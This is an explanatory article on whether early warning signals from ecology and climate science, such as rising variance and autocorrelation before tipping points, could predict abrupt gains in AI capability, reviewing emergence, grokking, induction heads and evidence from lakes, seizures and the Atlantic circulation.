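# Can early warning signals from ecology and climate science predict abrupt gains in AI capability?

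## Abrupt abilities and the idea of a statistical warning

An early warning signal is a statistic of a system's fluctuations or internal state that changes before an abrupt shift. Observers can measure it without knowing the system's equations. Ecologists and climate scientists look for such signals in lakes, ice sheets and other systems that may pass a tipping point, where a small further change abruptly moves the system into a different state. Neural networks, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also sometimes seem to change abruptly. An ability can be missing from every small version of a model, or for most of a model's training, and then appear within a short interval. Some researchers have therefore begun to look for the same signals in neural networks.

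### Training and its vocabulary

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which start out random. A training program feeds the network a batch of examples, computes the loss (a single number for how far the outputs fell short of the desired ones) and changes each weight slightly to lower the loss. The program repeats this training step thousands or millions of times. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the loss measures how badly the network predicts each next token.

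The network learns facts and skills from data. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, stresses in an explainer on emergence that programmers specify how the network learns but not how it will produce a given result. They find out what a model can do by testing it. Such a test, called an evaluation, consists of a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Developers can run it on the finished model or on a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved at one point in its training.

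The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights. Researchers can compare runs that differ only in seed to see how much of a result is due to chance. Scale is the size of a training run, measured by the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the amount of computation. Computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is a single arithmetic operation.

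As scale grows, the loss falls along a smooth curve that researchers can extrapolate, a pattern known as a scaling law. Scores on particular tasks change less smoothly.

### Emergence across scale

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the definition that most later work starts from. It calls an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger ...". Taken literally, this would cover an ability that grows slowly and steadily with size. CSET points out that the wording leaves out suddenness and unpredictability, though the paper's argument needs both. The intended meaning is clearer from the curves Wei and colleagues collected, where performance stays near random guessing up to some threshold of scale and then rises well above it.

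One of these curves comes from an arithmetic test that mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. Two families of models, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA, scored close to zero on it across several orders of magnitude of training computation. GPT-3's score then jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, in a model with 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA's at about 10²³ FLOPs, in a model with 68 billion. LaMDA thus needed roughly five times the parameters and five times the computation. Wei and colleagues also list 14 tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter model called PaLM beat chance while much larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not. They suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain this. The scale at which an ability appears therefore varies from one model family to another.

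The flat part of such a curve is easy to misread, even for a model's developers. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when given one worked example. GPT-3's developers reasonably suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause, and they proposed a different design. PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and used about eight times the computation of the largest GPT-3, later beat chance without that redesign, so more scale was enough.

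Wei and colleagues conceded that all-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look like a jump. Critics soon used this objection to argue against emergence itself.

### Emergence during training

Abrupt change also occurs within a single training run, where researchers can observe it much more closely. The best-known example is grokking, in which a network abruptly starts to perform well on unseen examples long after it has memorised the training examples.

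Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks of about 400,000 parameters to fill in arithmetic tables. Their main example is division modulo 97, which works like arithmetic on a clock with 97 hours. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 12 comes after 11. They trained the network on half of the equations and tested it on the other half to check whether it had learned the rule.

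The network reached near-perfect accuracy on the training half in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of learning until about step 100,000, and its accuracy approached perfection only near step 1,000,000. The loss on these unseen equations rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, so someone monitoring it would have seen the network getting worse and might reasonably have stopped the run.

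The change looks abrupt partly because the steps are plotted on a logarithmic axis, where the interval between 100,000 and 1,000,000 steps looks short although it covers nine-tenths of the run. Power and colleagues also chose the settings for this run to show how late generalisation can begin. They left out weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero and which helped networks generalise from less data in their other experiments.

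How long the networks take to generalise depends heavily on the amount of training data. On another task, combining rearrangements of five objects, when networks trained on between 25 and 30 per cent of all equations, removing one percentage point of the data increased the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. For some operations, the networks never generalised within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95 per cent of the equations. These failures are useful for testing a warning signal because they are cases where it should not raise an alarm.

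Later work showed that experimenters can control whether grokking occurs. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks like those where it first appeared. Grokking also occurs without neural networks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression and other simpler methods.

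Grokking depends on a fixed set of examples that the network sees over and over. Language models train mostly on fresh text, but they also show an abrupt jump, which involves induction heads. Attention heads are the components of a language model that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern by copying what followed it earlier in the text. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat". This takes two heads in different layers. One marks each token with the token before it, and the other uses those marks to find where the current token last occurred and copies what came next.

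*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tracked the formation of induction heads in 34 models. It also measured how much additional context improves a model's predictions, using the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. Early in training, this gain was below 0.15 nats, the natural-logarithm unit of loss. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it rose to about 0.4 nats, where it stayed for the rest of the run. A gain of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability, on a geometric average, at the 500th token as at the 50th. The induction heads formed in the same window. The change was large enough to leave a visible bump in the overall loss curve, where most individual skills leave no trace.

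The evidence linking induction heads to the ability is strong in small models. Single-layer networks, which cannot form the two-part circuit, showed no jump. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that one layer could form the circuit, the jump appeared. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their gain from context. The evidence is weaker in large models, where the researchers had only 15 points in time. They note that a coincidence is less surprising with so few points.

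Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, also found that the heads form as the loss suddenly drops. This supports the heads as an explanation of the ability, but it also means they give no advance warning of it. The timing may still follow a rule. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that in a simplified model the time until the heads emerge grows with the square of the length of text the network handles.

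*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) also gives evidence that a flat loss curve can hide changes inside a network. Gopalani and Hu trained one-layer networks to add neighbouring numbers in a sequence, using new examples at every step to rule out memorising. The loss plateaued and then dropped. Between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely moved, the network's attention was already shifting towards the right positions. Strengthening attention to those positions shortened the plateau, and weakening it lengthened the plateau, so the shift helped cause the drop. Their measure is limited as a warning signal because computing it requires knowing the correct attention pattern, and hence the solution, beforehand.

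### Three meanings of "before"

A warning has to come before the event, and for AI systems "before" can mean earlier in training, at a smaller model size, or in a model released earlier.

Measurements taken across training steps follow one network as it changes. Each value comes from a slightly adjusted version of the previous weights, which is close to what an ecologist gets from sampling one lake every week. Experimenters can measure small networks as often as they like, but for large ones they depend on which checkpoints were saved. The earliest public checkpoint of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, dates from step 150 and the next from step 600. Gopalani and Hu measured how similar the model's internal representations of different tokens were, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction, and found that similarity fell from about 0.93 at the first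 checkpoint to about 0.43 at the second. There is no public checkpoint between the two to show how the model changed.

When ability is plotted against model size, each point is a different network trained from its own random starting weights. A model family usually has only a handful of sizes. Nothing carries over from the 7-billion-parameter model to the 70-billion one, so it makes little sense to ask how fast "the system" recovers from a disturbance as it grows. Researchers can instead compare how much results vary between seeds at each size, if they can pay for the repeated runs. Power and colleagues ran three or seven seeds per setting, but their networks fit on a single graphics chip, and developers are unlikely to train a frontier model seven times to measure this variation.

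The release sequence, the one the public sees, is the messiest because models come out at irregular intervals and can differ in size, data and training method all at once. In a recent case, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with no deliberate weak point, and set OpenAI's models to break in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, while the two later models succeeded in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 11 out of 11 and 12 out of 12, and quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the setup contained a misconfiguration,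 so the result doesn't show what the public versions would do.

That series has only three scores, a zero followed by two perfect scores, so no statistic of fluctuations can work on it. Tests with graded difficulty provide slightly more data. The security-testing company Irregular tried GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on hacking challenges of varying difficulty. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success rose from 14 to 63 per cent on the easy challenges and from 17 to 39 per cent on the hard ones, and neither model solved any in the top "elite" class. Sol's own results had not indicated that a step this large was coming, since Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* rated it only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5.

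### What advance notice would be worth

Early warning signals in ecology and climate science are based on the idea that a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears a tipping point. Its fluctuations therefore grow wider, and each measurement becomes more like the one before it. Researchers have studied these signs in ecosystems, in the climate and in the brain before epileptic seizures, according to *TokaMind for Power Grid* (2026), a paper that applies them to electricity networks. The idea is attractive for AI because evaluations can find only the abilities that somebody thought to test. A general sign of instability might show up during training even when nobody had guessed what was coming, although it would not be enough to tell whether the new ability was as harmless as long division or as dangerous as breaking into computers.

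Developers could use the time that an early warning would give them. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in Astra, then unreleased, and it paused some work and slowed the model down, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) attributes the delay to safety testing. Such testing examines an existing model, so at best it detects a dangerous ability soon after it has formed. A signal that changed earlier in the training run would let a developer tighten security or save checkpoints more often before anyone could steal or misuse the ability. But a false alarm could needlessly delay a very expensive run.

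Regulators and outside testers need even longer, because good tests are slow to build. Zero Energy took five months to build. CSET notes that almost a year passed after GPT-4's release before researchers had designed and run a trial of whether language models help people plan biological attacks. It worries that a sudden jump could bring a threat before anyone has time to prepare. Olsson and colleagues worry that if useful abilities can form abruptly in training, harmful habits might too.

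Whether early warning signals from ecology and climate science can predict abrupt gains in AI capability depends on two questions. Does the network itself go through an abrupt transition, or does only a score jump while the network improves steadily? If the transition is real, does something measurable change early and reliably enough for people to act on it?

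## How a system can signal that it is about to tip

Many systems tip because the forces that return them to their usual state weaken and finally disappear. As these forces weaken, the system recovers more slowly from disturbances and fluctuates more widely. Similarly, when a bowl is made shallower, a marble inside it rolls further after a knock and takes longer to return to the bottom.

*Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) uses a simple ecological model of a resource, such as pasture, that regrows while animals graze on it. As the grazing rate rises, the pasture thins gradually until, at a rate of about 2.6, it collapses to an overgrazed state. It then recovers only if the rate falls below a second, lower threshold.

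In this model, the amount of pasture is the state of the system and the grazing rate is the outside condition. The collapse happens at a bifurcation, which is a change in the number or stability of a system's resting states as an outside condition varies. Once grazing passes the threshold, the pasture no longer has a healthy level at which it can settle. As grazing approaches that threshold, the pasture recovers more and more slowly, which researchers call critical slowing down.

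### From a restoring force to two statistics

Suppose y is the system's distance from its resting state. When y is small, the pull back towards rest is nearly proportional to y. Without further disturbances, y then changes at the rate −αy, where α is the restoring rate, which measures how quickly a disturbed system returns to rest. After a time t, a disturbance shrinks to e^(−αt) of its original size, so it falls to about 37 per cent after a time 1/α.

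Real systems also receive a constant stream of small knocks. Adding them gives the equation from which most of the theory starts:

dy = −αy dt + σ dW

Here dy is the change in y over a very short time dt, and dW is a random push with an average of zero and a variance of dt, independent of all earlier pushes. σ sets the strength of the noise. In *From trends to optimized forecasts*, Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) reach this equation by holding the outside condition constant at its present value, which is reasonable if that condition changes much more slowly than the system recovers.

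Now suppose that an observer records y at regular intervals of length Δ. Between two records, the old displacement decays by the factor e^(−αΔ) and some new noise accumulates. Each record is therefore a fixed fraction φ of the previous one plus fresh noise, with

φ = e^(−αΔ)

The noise added at each step is independent of the previous measurement, so φ is also the correlation between consecutive measurements, known as the lag-1 autocorrelation. As α falls towards zero, φ rises towards 1.

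The variance follows from a balance. Over a short time dt, the restoring pull removes 2α dt of whatever variance the fluctuations have, and the noise adds σ² dt. The two cancel when

variance = σ²/2α

Halving the restoring rate therefore doubles the variance. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) uses both formulas to look for instability in the system of currents that carries warm surface water north through the Atlantic.

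The noise strength σ affects the variance but not the autocorrelation φ. If the knocks get stronger while the bowl keeps its shape, only the variance rises, which is a good reason to look at both.

### A worked example: the fold

These formulas explain why α should fall before a system tips only if we also assume a particular kind of bifurcation, usually the fold (also called the saddle-node). At a fold, a stable resting state meets an unstable one and both vanish, which is how the pasture collapses.

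Close to the threshold, every fold has the same mathematical form. If x is the state and p is the outside condition, measured so that the threshold lies at p = 0, then x changes at the rate ax² + bp, where a and b are constants. With a = b = 1, the rate is x² + p. When p is negative, the rate is zero at two values of x, −√|p| and +√|p|. The lower one is stable, like the bottom of the bowl, and the upper one is unstable, like its rim. As p rises towards zero, the bottom and the rim approach each other, and once p is positive, neither exists.

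The restoring rate is the steepness of the pull at the stable state. The slope of x² + p is 2x, which at x = −√|p| equals −2√|p|, so α = 2√|p|. With the constants put back in, it becomes

α = 2√|abp|

Squaring both sides shows that α² is proportional to the distance from the threshold. If p approaches zero at a steady speed, α² falls along a straight line. The table shows the results for |ab| = 1, constant noise and one measurement per unit of time (Δ = 1).

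| Condition p | α | α² | φ | Variance, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1 |
| −0.16 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.25 |
| −0.09 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 1.7 |
| −0.04 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 2.5 |
| −0.01 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.82 | 5 |
| −0.0025 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 10 |

The variance grows tenfold, and more than half of that rise comes after the system has covered 96 per cent of the distance to the threshold. At p = −0.04, with 84 per cent of the distance covered, the variance has grown only 2.5 times. Autocorrelation rises more evenly, though it can increase less because it cannot exceed 1.

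Other bifurcations follow different rules. Du Plessis and colleagues note that α itself falls in a straight line as a system approaches a Hopf bifurcation, where a resting state gives way to oscillations. Halfway to the threshold, a system approaching a fold still has 71 per cent of its starting restoring rate, while one approaching a Hopf bifurcation has 50 per cent. Extrapolating to the moment of tipping therefore requires knowing, or guessing, which kind of bifurcation lies ahead.

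The slowing is a measurable physical effect. In *Critical Slowing Down in a Real Physical System*, Marconi, Alfaro-Bittner and colleagues (2024) held a laser at various power levels near the threshold where it begins to emit light. They disturbed it by changing the loss of light inside it for a millionth of a second, and timed the response. Individual responses varied a great deal near the threshold, so they repeated the disturbance 100 times at each power level and averaged the responses. The average response lasted longest at the threshold.

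### The procedure in practice

Few systems tolerate deliberate disturbance, so researchers usually have to rely on natural fluctuations. Dakos and colleagues demonstrated the standard procedure on data from a simulated pasture with a known fold. They raised the grazing rate steadily over 1,000 time steps, adding random disturbances and measurement error. The pasture collapsed at about step 970, and they analysed only the data from before the collapse.

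Dakos and colleagues began by removing the slow trend, a step known as detrending. The average drifts as grazing increases and the pasture thins, and this drift makes neighbouring measurements look alike and widens the spread even if α never changes. To remove the drift, they drew a smooth curve through the data and kept the differences from it. The curve's flexibility matters a lot, because a very stiff curve leaves some of the drift in and a very flexible one subtracts the fluctuations too. With the most flexible curves, the trend in standard deviation (the square root of the variance) sometimes turned negative, which would have hidden the warning.

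Next, they calculated the autocorrelation and the standard deviation in a rolling window, a stretch of 485 consecutive points that moved forward one step at a time. A short window gives erratic estimates, while a long one mixes recent data with data from when the system was still stable, making the change harder to see. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, suggest using at least 30 to 50 observations per window.

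Even a reasonable window becomes less informative near the threshold, because the slowing that produces the signal also leaves fewer independent fluctuations from which to estimate it. For closely spaced measurements, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen derive a relative error in the estimated variance of about √(2/αT), where α is the recovery rate and T is the length of the window. αT is roughly the number of times the system could recover within the window. With T = 50, the error rises from 20 per cent to 63 per cent as α falls from 1 to 0.1.

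A long sampling interval can also hide the signal. If the observer in the worked example measured every five time units instead of every one, the autocorrelation at p = −0.04 would still be only 0.14 instead of 0.67. Filling gaps by interpolation inflates the autocorrelation, because the interpolated points resemble their neighbours.

The rolling window turns the original record into a new series, such as one of autocorrelation values. Researchers usually summarise the trend in this series with Kendall's τ, which is the share of all pairs of values in which the later value is higher minus the share in which it is lower. A series that always rises scores 1 and one that always falls scores −1. In the pasture data, autocorrelation scored 0.94. Kendall's τ does not measure the size of the changes, so a tiny but steady increase scores as well as a tenfold surge, and a large increase with swings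 along the way may score poorly.

A high τ is also weaker evidence than it looks. Neighbouring windows share all but one of their points, so the new series is smooth and easily drifts up or down by chance. The pasture record has room for only two windows that do not overlap. To test how often chance alone would produce such a trend, Dakos and colleagues generated 1,000 surrogate series, artificial records with the same correlations as the detrended data but no approaching threshold. At most one in a thousand had an autocorrelation trend as strong as the pasture record's. Although the pasture simulation was built to tip, its trend in standard deviation missed the usual 5 per cent cut-off, because about 7 per cent of the surrogates had one as strong.

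A test against surrogates can rule out only the explanation that the surrogates were built to represent. If they come from a model with constant noise, the test cannot rule out that the noise grew. Du Plessis and colleagues describe several ways to make surrogates, including shuffling the timing of the record's component waves and resampling whole blocks of data. They report that researchers still disagree about which method suits which record.

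These choices give an analyst considerable freedom, so a trend that appears at only one window length deserves little trust. Dakos and colleagues repeated their analysis with many window lengths and degrees of smoothing, and autocorrelation rose in every combination. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, point out that such choices affect how well the method detects a shift, and that many ecological records have no data for calibrating them.

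### Four conditions

Du Plessis and colleagues list four conditions that the method assumes:

1. The system passes slowly through a bifurcation at which a stable resting state loses its stability.
2. The noise is simple, with each push independent of the last, and small enough for the straight-line approximation to hold.
3. The data are good enough, and frequent enough, to estimate the restoring rate.
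4. The system is already close to the threshold and approaches it slowly and steadily.

They add that it is often unclear how to check whether a given system meets the conditions. This helps explain the signals' mixed record in nature and is a reason not to assume that a neural network meets them.

The requirement of a bifurcation with a flattening bowl rules out some systems that do tip. Boettiger and colleagues describe a predator and prey model in which the variance of the prey population falls before the population collapses. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes discuss another case, in which the bowl becomes narrower and steeper as the threshold approaches, so variance and autocorrelation both fall. They recommend testing for a trend in either direction unless a model of the system predicts which to expect. Variance and autocorrelation can also rise when there is no threshold, as in another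 model that Boettiger and colleagues describe, where prey decline smoothly as predation increases.

Changes in the noise can make these statistics misleading. If the weather becomes more variable, an ecosystem's variance will rise even if the ecosystem has not lost stability. Noise also raises autocorrelation when successive disturbances resemble each other, so comparing the two statistics is not a complete safeguard. *Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* (2024), which studies the same Atlantic circulation, therefore also estimates the restoring rate with a method that corrects for changes in the variance and autocorrelation of the noise.

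The data can also change when the system doesn't. *Evidence lacking for a pending collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (2023) shows apparent warning signals in ocean salinity emerging as measurement coverage improved.

Whether a warning appears also depends on which quantity people measure. A system with many variables usually slows down in only one particular combination of them. *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (Lohmann, 2025) demonstrates this with a simplified model of the Atlantic in which the flow depends on the difference between scaled temperature and scaled salinity. Near the threshold, the two fluctuate together, so their difference hardly changes. The variance of the flow therefore barely rises until the collapse is very close, even though the flow is what collapses. The sum of the two gives a strong warning,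 but people would have little reason to choose it without knowing the model.

Being close to the threshold matters most when forecasting a date. Near a fold, α² falls in a straight line, so extending that line to zero gives an estimate of when the system will tip. Lohmann shows that this method can fail even in systems with a single variable. One of his examples changes at the rate x − x³ + μ, where μ is the outside condition. In this example, α² is about 9.2 at μ = −0.4 and 4 at μ = 0. A straight line through those points reaches zero at about μ = 0.31, but the threshold is at about 0.38, so the forecast date is too early. In a simple model of sea ice, the same method gives a date that is too late.

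Even a well-timed warning doesn't show what will happen after the system tips. The restoring rate depends on the shape of the bowl near the bottom, which doesn't determine how far the marble will roll once it escapes. In Lohmann's model, water sinks in two regions, and depending on the settings, either one region shuts down or both do. Temperature plus salinity in the more vulnerable region fluctuates more and more before either outcome.

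### Tipping by bifurcation, by noise and by speed

Critical slowing down occurs as a system approaches a bifurcation, where a gradual change in outside conditions removes its resting state. Systems can also tip while the resting state is still stable, either because noise pushes them out of it or because conditions change too fast for them to follow. Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues note in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) that such transitions can occur without pronounced slowing down.

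In noise-induced tipping, a run of random pushes carries the marble over the rim. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen give a formula for the average wait, which depends exponentially on the height of the rim relative to the noise. For the fold in the table with a noise strength of σ = 0.1, the wait is about 14,000 time units at p = −0.09 but only about 130 at p = −0.04. The second figure is rough because the formula assumes weak noise. If p stays fixed at −0.04, the system will eventually tip even though α has not changed, and there is no trend to detect. A growing σ makes this kind of tipping more likely and also raises the variance, even though the bowl has not flattened.

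Noise also reduces the time during which a genuine warning is useful. At p = −0.04 in the worked example, the variance has only just become noticeably larger, and the system may already be about to jump. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen examine this problem in a simulated Atlantic that takes 110 years to reach its threshold, using a rolling window of 50 years. An increase in variance becomes statistically detectable about 47 years before the threshold. From about 16 years before it, the average wait for a noise-induced collapse is shorter than the window, so the variance is a dependable warning for about 30 years. Autocorrelation is less useful because it needs about 75 years of data at the point where the variance needs 50.

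Rate-induced tipping happens when the resting state moves too fast for the system to follow. The fold equation can show this with p fixed at −0.25, so that α = 1, and the whole bowl sliding sideways at speed r, away from the rim that the marble might cross. The marble lags behind the moving bottom. Relative to the bowl, the sliding acts like a constant push towards the rim, and the rate of change becomes x² − 0.25 + r. If r is below 0.25, the marble settles a little way up the side, but if r is above 0.25, it has nowhere to settle and goes over the rim. The bowl keeps its shape throughout, so measuring that shape at any moment would still give α = 1. To foresee this kind of tipping, an observer needs to know how fast conditions will change.

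Changing conditions quickly can make the warning unreliable even where there is a true bifurcation. Marconi and colleagues repeated their laser experiment while steadily raising the power instead of holding it constant. The laser switched on above its usual threshold, and its recovery was slowest at that delayed point. The faster they raised the power, the longer the delay. In theory, recovery should be slowest 1.6 per cent above the threshold at the lowest of the three speeds they tested and 6.4 per cent above it at the highest, and the measurements partly agreed. When they lowered the power to switch the laser off, recovery slowed beforehand and was slowest at the threshold itself, so the warning worked only in that direction.

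### Skewness and flickering

Two further signs come from the shape of the bowl away from its bottom. In the fold equation, the pull towards rest is weaker on the side facing the rim. The marble therefore strays further that way, and its recorded positions become lopsided, which statisticians measure as skewness. This is a weak signal. In the pasture simulation, skewness moved in the expected direction, but chance could easily have produced a trend as strong.

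Flickering occurs when strong noise pushes the system back and forth between two states before it settles in the new one. Dakos and colleagues produced it in a second pasture simulation, which had five times the noise and ran for 10,000 steps. From about step 2,000, the pasture entered the overgrazed state more and more often. Its standard deviation rose until about step 8,000, then fell because the pasture was by then overgrazed most of the time. A falling standard deviation can therefore mean that a shift is nearly complete. Flickering is good evidence that a second state exists, but it appears only once the system has started entering that state.

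## How well the signals have worked in nature

Early warning signals have worked best in experiments where researchers knew that a threshold lay ahead. In records of lakes, brains and animal populations that nobody pushed towards a threshold, the signals have mostly done little better than chance.

Much of this work goes back to a 2009 review by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*. It proposed that critical slowing down could be an early sign of sudden shifts in systems as different as ecosystems and the epileptic brain.

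### Experiments with a known threshold

Boettiger and colleagues describe several laboratory tests of early warning signals. Yeast populations that could survive only above a certain density showed rising variance and autocorrelation as experimenters reduced their density towards that threshold. Cyanobacteria under harmful light recovered more slowly from disturbances as they neared collapse. Water fleas with a shrinking food supply showed similar signs before dying out, but such a population declines smoothly to zero, so counting the animals would probably have been enough to predict the extinction.

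In the best-known test, Stephen Carpenter and colleagues (2011) added predatory fish to a Wisconsin lake over three years and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. The adult predators eat fish that compete with their young, so once there are enough adults, more young survive and the predators take over. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes report that variance and autocorrelation in measurements of the water and plankton rose as the food web approached this shift. These increases were visible more than a year before the shift was complete.

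The neighbouring lake had the same weather, so if a hot summer had made the plankton more variable, variance would have risen in both lakes. But this was only one pair of lakes, and the researchers knew beforehand which one would shift and why. The experiment shows that the signals can appear in a whole ecosystem, but not how often they appear in lakes that are not about to shift.

### Lakes, brains and beehives

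O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested the signals on long plankton records from nine lakes. They counted an abrupt change as a tipping point only if the plankton data jumped over time, jumped again when plotted against temperature and nutrients, and fell into two distinct clusters of values. They checked plant and animal plankton separately in each lake, and only four of these 18 cases qualified. After removing the data from each shift onwards, they had between 9 and 30 years per lake. They tested the signals on 44 series that led up to a tipping point and 242 that did not.

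The standard rolling-window method, applied to one series at a time, had an estimated 0.29 probability of classifying a yearly series correctly, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The best method combined several series and compared each new value with all the earlier ones. It reached 0.71 on yearly data and 0.59 on monthly data, but both 95 per cent credible intervals include 0.5. These results overstate the methods' accuracy, because O'Brien and colleagues had chosen the way of removing trends and seasons that worked best on the lakes that tipped.

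The signals may be slightly more reliable than these results suggest. The labels are a best guess, since records alone cannot always distinguish a tipping point from a steep but reversible change. O'Brien and colleagues also used each genus of plankton to represent its whole lake, although some species slow down much more visibly than others. But a lake manager would face the same problems, usually with worse data. Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026) note in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* that many warning methods need longer and better records than ecologists have.

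Early warning signals failed in epilepsy, and short records can't explain why. Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019), in *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*, analysed 2,056 hours of recordings from electrodes inside the brains of 28 patients, covering 105 seizures. They compared variance and autocorrelation in the four hours before each seizure with the rest of the recording. To see what chance would produce, they repeated the comparison with 19 sets of shuffled seizure times for each patient.

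About one in seven of the 1,647 recording sites passed this test, compared with the one in twenty expected by chance. At most of those sites, however, the indicators fell before seizures, whereas slowing down would make them rise. After further checks, only two or three patients still showed signs of slowing, at 1 to 2 per cent of their sites. Periods shorter than four hours gave similar results.

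Both indicators also followed a strong daily rhythm, which Wilkat and colleagues link to sleep. A short recording that happened to end in a seizure could show a convincing trend unrelated to the seizure. The researchers suggest that seizures may be transitions triggered by noise or by rapidly changing conditions, which slowing need not precede.

The results for animals are no better. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) examines whether the signals separate honey bee colonies that later collapsed from those that survived, and concludes that they give no warning a beekeeper could act on. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* reports no warning signals in either bird species. Nobody yet knew whether those birds were heading for a crash, so the result could be a correct all-clear or a missed warning,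 and conservation managers always face this uncertainty.

### A date for the Atlantic

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen estimated when the Atlantic overturning circulation would collapse. They assumed that it is approaching a fold, fitted a model of a fold to a long record of sea surface temperature, and extended the trend. Their estimate was around the middle of this century, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2025 to 2095.

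They obtained such an interval by simulating the fitted model many times and estimating the date again from each simulation, as Du Plessis and colleagues explain. The interval therefore shows how far chance could have moved the estimate if the model is right. It does not account for the possibility that the model is wrong, which is probably the larger worry.

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues replied in 2024 that the uncertainties are too large to predict tipping times for major parts of the Earth system from historical data. The assumption of a fold is one source of doubt. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) notes that even when a simulated circulation collapses, it is unclear whether the circulation has moved between two stable states or is in a long temporary response.

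The warning signs could also have a cause other than an approaching tipping point. Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, ran two versions of a simple model of the Atlantic circulation. The circulation tipped when the feedback between salinity and the current was strong, but declined smoothly and reversibly when it was weak. Autocorrelation, variance and a corrected estimate of the restoring rate all gave statistically significant warnings in both versions.

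Rietkerk and colleagues also examined a climate simulation covering 150 years, including the Samalas eruption of 1257. Autocorrelation appeared to rise significantly across 20 per cent of the Earth's surface, and variance across 24 per cent. But neighbouring places have similar weather, so a false alarm in one place tends to come with others nearby. Once the researchers allowed for this, neither result was significant.

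The problem extends beyond the climate. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the signals but never tip.

Researchers still disagree about whether the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) is nearing a tipping point. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) takes the warning signals as evidence that it is, while *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) questions whether the circulation has weakened at all. Predicting a date for the tipping point seems premature while that question is open.

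### Choosing only the histories that ended in a shift

Many apparent successes come from studies that looked only at systems known to have tipped. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) compares this with a mistake in a Californian criminal trial. The prosecution argued that a random innocent person was very unlikely to match the culprit's description, and the court took this to mean that anyone who matched was very unlikely to be innocent. But in a large city, several innocent people may match. Likewise, even if variance rises in most lakes before they tip, most of the lakes where it rises may never tip.

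Selecting only records that end in a shift can even create the trend. In a simple example, a lake's stability never changes. Each year its distance from its resting state halves, and then a random disturbance adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability. The lake tips if the distance reaches 1.8. If it starts at rest, it can tip within four years only if all four disturbances are upward, which has a 1 in 16 chance. Every lake that tips in that time therefore has the same rising record of 1, 1.5 and 1.75 before the shift.

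An ecologist who studies only the lakes that tipped will see the squared distance from rest triple in three years, from 1 to about 3.1. Over all 16 histories, the average rises only from 1 to 1.3 and is levelling off. Every tipped lake showed the warning, but half of the lakes whose distance from rest climbs through 1, 1.5 and 1.75 get a downward push in the fourth year and fall back almost to rest. The climb shows that chance has carried a lake close to the edge, but the lake was never becoming less stable.

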